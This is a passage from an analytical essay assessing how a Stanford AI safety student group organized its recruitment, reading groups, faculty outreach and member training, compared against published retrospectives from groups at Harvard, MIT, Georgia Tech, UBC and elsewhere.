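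Edwards may have meant CS 120, a graded course on AI safety. Its earliest surviving public schedule, from autumn 2024, lists the lecturer only as "Max" (Stanford, 2024). This is probably Max Lamparth, who co-wrote the escalation paper with Mukobi. Stanford Brainstorm, a university group that worked with Lamparth, describes him as a postdoctoral fellow at both SERI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which fits what Edwards said. But the 2024 course ran a year later than the class Edwards announced, so the match is likely but not certain.

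The autumn 2025 schedule included lectures on human preferences, interpretability, attacks on models and the supervision of advanced AI, with guests from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanford, 2025). Students had weekly quizzes and a final project worth a third of the grade. The course also covered fairness and the limits of training data, so it addressed some of Gebru's concerns as well as SAIA's. Another Stanford course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, deals more directly with whether a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

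There is no evidence that SAIA brought these courses about. Faculty interest was growing after ChatGPT anyway, and the group had chosen not to lobby skeptical professors. The courses change what a student group is for. Students can now find a good introduction to AI safety in the course catalog, but they are less likely to find regular career advice there, or people to work with after the term ends.

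## Do other student groups' reports support the Stanford group's choices?

SAIA published no figures showing which of its choices worked, but organizers at other universities faced the same choices and wrote about them. The closest comparison is with the groups at Harvard and MIT, which expanded in the autumn of 2022, just as SAIA was starting its first full year. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) describes how a reading group of about 15 students grew into two large organizations in three months. More than 230 people applied for the introductory course, about 130 enrolled in 13 reading groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote. The groups also opened an office at Harvard and held their two large retreats. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week, compared with the four organizers in Mukobi's staffing estimate.

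In 2024, organizers from thirteen groups pooled their opinions. After an online meeting in June, groups at seven universities separately wrote accounts of about two pages each, so that they wouldn't just adopt each other's views. In August, around 15 organizers at a workshop voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them. The votes show what organizers believed, not measured results. Most claims drew about a dozen votes, so one person changing sides could turn a 7 to 5 vote into a tie.

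SAIA may have been one of the thirteen. Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, planned to start a support project for student groups by spending a month with those at Harvard, Stanford and MIT. Even if SAIA didn't vote, the voters had probably picked up some of its ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence for SAIA's choices than it looks.

### Wide outreach and open admission

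Other reports support Mukobi's reliance on mailing lists. The 2024 organizers were very confident that mass emails work. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv of Georgia Tech rated lists for particular majors and degree levels as the best value of any outreach. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh of the University of British Columbia (UBC) found department newsletters by far the most effective method. Their classroom announcements, which Mukobi had also planned, were much less effective. Two club fairs brought in about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising students.

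The Harvard and MIT organizers recruited more narrowly. They advertised to advanced computer science and math classes, asked members to message their friends, and presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. Mukobi's draft invitation went to everyone and started with the danger. The 2024 voters agreed with him about mentioning catastrophic risk in advertising, by 9 to 0.5 (the tally includes half-votes). But they also voted 8 to 3.5 against being as truthful as possible if that included sounding "doomy". The second vote is hard to defend if organizers expect a disaster, because students should know what the people recruiting them believe.

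UBC's experience is a practical reason to be frank. Its founders defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes, and members who cared most about extinction were consistently outnumbered. The others kept steering discussions towards present-day harms, which wasn't what the founders had intended. SAIA probably avoided some of this by choosing a narrower name and writing blunter emails.

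Open admission has less support. Mukobi wanted students to join a reading group by leaving a name and an email address. The 2024 voters were 9 to 2 in favor of accepting fewer than half of applicants if enough people apply. They also thought an application that takes at least 15 minutes would screen out people likely to quit.

Khire, yix and colleagues, however, reported in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that Georgia Tech's group accepted about 58 of 150 applicants to its technical course in the autumn and lost several great ones because it had no room. They concluded that selection is noisy and that groups should run more courses if they have promising applicants. For SAIA, a longer application form looks better than a strict quota. It would have taken the organizers little effort and could have included the missing question about career plans.

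### Reading at home

SAIA expected participants to do the reading before each meeting, while the Harvard and MIT organizers had theirs read during the meeting. They lengthened the AGISF course from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour ones, with food, and reported much better comprehension and discussion. The 2024 voters preferred this format by 9 to 2, although many of their groups, perhaps most, still assigned reading at home. The Harvard group, now called AISST, kept the format. Its 2024 page for the *Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes eight weeks of meetings with dinner and no outside work.

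The Harvard and MIT version moves work from participants to facilitators. Participants spend about 28 hours on the standard course, including two and a half hours of preparation a week, compared with 20 hours on the Harvard and MIT version. A facilitator's meeting time nearly doubles, from 10.5 hours to 20. SAIA had budgeted two hours a week per reading group, so the longer meetings would have fit but left no time to prepare. A ten-week course would also have been too long for a Stanford quarter, though Harvard's later eight-week version could have worked.

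Harvard and MIT had participants read during meetings, but despite the better discussions, they retained only about 46 percent of them. Georgia Tech assigned reading at home in 2025–26. Its technical groups ended at about half their starting size, while its policy groups kept 85 percent of their participants. Georgia Tech's organizers were nevertheless considering in-session reading because many fellows had stopped preparing. In a new group at the University of Buenos Aires, most participants did the reading, but almost nobody did the exercises.

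Mukobi had suspected that groups of ten were too large. In his comment on the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, he also noticed that 14 of the 15 people in the governance groups had stayed, and guessed that most of them were already interested in governance. Khire and colleagues instead suggested starting technical groups with 10 to 12 people because so many leave, although they thought five or six was the best size for a discussion. If SAIA lost participants at the same rate, its groups of eight would end with four.

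The Harvard and MIT organizers attributed much worse dropout at MIT to starting later there, having no office and attracting fewer groups of friends. They also regretted leaving recent interpretability research, which many participants liked best, until weeks seven and eight, when many had already dropped out.

SAIA could have copied the practice of reading in meetings fairly easily. Matching the facilitators would have been harder, because all but one had done research on their group's topic and most were PhD students.

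### Distance from effective altruism

Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford's EA group and SERI before he helped set up MIT AI Alignment. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), he reported that AI safety programs at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA programs, with similar outreach. They also attracted around two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or done significant research, while very few such students joined the EA programs. He thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though the ratios were slightly lower.

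This is good evidence that an AI club could reach more Stanford students than an EA club, although he gave no Stanford numbers. It is weaker evidence that the EA name puts students off, because the clubs differed in subject as well as name. An EA club can also teach a popular AI course, as Georgia Tech's did in 2022. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon added that few people there came to both AI safety and EA events, which suggests a second club reaches different students.

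Jeyapragasan also argued that AI safety groups engage graduate students and professors better, and that their organizers learn things they can use in their careers. He thought many people who work full-time on AI risk aren't mainly motivated by impartial altruism. If so, requiring an interest in EA would exclude people who could do the work. He also thought the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had hurt EA's reputation, but less among students than he had expected.

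He acknowledged that AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know whether eager applicants would go on to useful careers. Many of the people he expected to do the most good had come to AI through EA and, he thought, wouldn't have started at an AI safety group. He had also seen less emphasis on careful reasoning in the AI groups. One reader replied that sign-ups are an incomplete measure, because people who join EA often stay for years and give it much of their time. Another objected to putting "all our eggs in one highly speculative basket".

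Gledhill (2023), in *Why EA Community building*, argued for keeping EA groups alongside AI safety groups. Gledhill cited a 2020 survey of people in EA and longtermism, in which 42 percent mentioned local groups. Gledhill also argued that some talented students are interested in how to do the most good but wouldn't come to a talk on AI, and that an EA network would still be useful if AI turned out to be less dangerous than expected. The survey figure doesn't help much in comparing the two kinds of group, because the respondents were already involved and there were hardly any AI safety groups in 2020. The point about students is stronger, because a university with only an AI club would miss those who care more about doing good than about AI.

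Neither of them wanted to close one kind of club in favor of the other, and Stanford had both. The 2024 organizers were unsure whether AI groups should actively distance themselves from EA, but only 3.5 agreed that it was fine to co-host socials or coworking sessions with an EA club, while 9 disagreed. SAIA ran its own programs but shared a co-president with the EA club and got referrals from it. That arrangement looks sensible on this evidence, because it could reach students who disliked EA without losing those who came through EA.

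### Caution towards professors

Of SAIA's choices, the decision to leave skeptical professors until later has the least support in other groups' reports. The 2024 voters voted 8 to 3 that most groups were doing too little outreach to faculty, and in their written conclusions they applied this to large groups in particular.

The Georgia Tech group's experience shows that a group can gain from involving faculty. Yixiong and Parv wrote that the group had long struggled to offer research because no professors were actively interested and outside mentoring programs filled up quickly. The organizers then began recruiting faculty as mentors and managing the projects themselves. They also adapted a tabletop exercise about the arrival of AGI, which drew senior faculty "even if they thought the game conditions were ridiculous".

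In 2025–26, the group's leaders met one-on-one with about eight more professors. According to Khire and colleagues, this led to several new research projects and a free conference room. At least six faculty members verbally committed to contributing to a proposed AI safety research center, and the dean of computing gave permission to go ahead.

Faculty outreach went less well elsewhere. The UBC founders emailed a few professors and went to networking events but found outreach difficult, partly because they had little time and few professors shared their concerns. In 2023, one EA organizer worried that students could annoy professors and make the whole field less credible. Mukobi had a similar fear.

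Georgia Tech's group also worked at an easier time. By 2025, well-known computer scientists had been warning about AI for two years, whereas Mukobi made his plan before ChatGPT came out. Some delay in approaching professors was reasonable in 2022, but waiting for a better reputation may have been a mistake even then, because one friendly professor can give a group the reputation Mukobi thought it needed. In Buenos Aires, an enthusiastic faculty member vouched for the new group in emails to students and came to most of its sessions.

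### Research and training for members

Other groups' reports give limited support to Mukobi's hope that members would publish research as students. The 2024 voters agreed 7 to 5 that research projects are generally good after an introductory course. Groups that had tried such projects had mixed success at best, and the organizers generally preferred to refer members to specialized programs such as MATS.

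Harvard and MIT paired 20 students with mentors, but the program didn't launch until late October, and most students did little research that term. One organizer guessed that almost none had done research before and that the main benefit was learning. When a University of Southern California (USC) organizer asked whether students there should lead their own projects, he advised against it unless they had experienced mentors. Badly supervised projects can frustrate students and put them off the field.

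Later attempts support his view. Georgia Tech's organizers supplied project ideas and mentored the teams themselves, but they expected only two of six projects to produce anything publishable, and both took far longer than planned. At UBC, nobody completed the optional project during reading break, and only two people came to a later one-day project event in the week before finals.

A University of Chicago organizer was more positive, finding that experienced organizers could manage projects with only a little outside mentoring and that a first research experience might help a student get a first safety job about a year sooner. Georgia Tech's organizers doubted that many students needed a first research experience, because fewer than 5 percent of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no previous exposure to research.

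Georgia Tech's training groups closely resembled SAIA's weekly coworking sessions. Students there worked through the ARENA curriculum, a demanding course in the programming skills that alignment research requires, and kept each other accountable. About 40 people took part, and only two were still working with the student group when it ended the program in 2026. The organizers concluded that they couldn't teach such hard material with so little contact.

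UBC kept most of its 15 ARENA participants by giving them four hours a week with dinner and a PhD student to help, but after seven weeks they were only halfway through the first chapter. Both results suggest that SAIA's members would have needed a knowledgeable teacher in the room as well as each other. Another option was to put technical work into the introductory course. USC's organizers did this and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds, according to *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs*. The 2024 voters opposed requiring hands-on work in every introductory course, by 7 to 2.5.

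Mukobi's use of one-on-ones has better support. Khire and colleagues called them "probably your most underused tool" and traced several of their best recruits to a single dinner or conversation. But Georgia Tech's leaders together held about four a week with new people, while SAIA's plan called for 20.

### How many stay, and what they do next

Yixiong and Parv estimated that more than 90 percent of Georgia Tech's organizers and engaged members had taken its introductory course, but that fewer than 20 percent of those who took it became engaged members. At that rate, SAIA's planned intake of 64 would produce at most 12 core members. Four organizers could have met all of them weekly and still had slots free. The plan would therefore have been easier to staff in its first term, but it would have moved fewer students towards careers.

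The 20 percent rate is the Georgia Tech organizers' own rough estimate from one year, and it may not apply to Stanford. Unlike Georgia Tech's "engaged members," SAIA's core members also had to seem promising to SAIA's organizers, which would lower the number. But SAIA promised its core members much more help with finding jobs, and Stanford is closer to the main AI companies, so more students might have stayed.

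People can stay in a club without changing careers. UBC's founders asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people at the first session to 3.69 among 16 at the last, and the median stayed at 3.5. The answers were anonymous, so individuals' first and last ratings can't be compared, and the rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind. If the 16 had all answered the first time and the other six had averaged about 2.7, the absence of those six would account for the whole rise.

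Josh, one of the founders, had hoped strong arguments would be enough to persuade many students and was surprised by how little changed. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and he thought the group had influenced at least some of them. He suspected others saw the careers as too competitive or weren't in a position to take on the uncertainty.

Competition for jobs can also push graduates into capabilities work. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, one reader guessed that AI safety groups produced about one capabilities researcher's worth of work for every 20 safety researchers' worth. Others thought that was too optimistic, and some knew people who had taken or applied for capabilities jobs when safety jobs were hard to get. Mukobi's plan could still work at a much worse ratio, but hearing the arguments for AI safety did not remove these graduates'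 need for a job.

Georgia Tech reported the best results. More than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety in 2025–26, when the group accepted over 150 people into its courses. But almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship or seemed likely to stay in the field had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so some of them might have entered the field without the club. The successes also included organizers such as Parv, who became chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* similarly says that the most impactful careers to come out of such groups have often been the organizers' own. However, at least one former member credited the club with introducing them to existential risk and eventually leading them to work on AI safety full-time.
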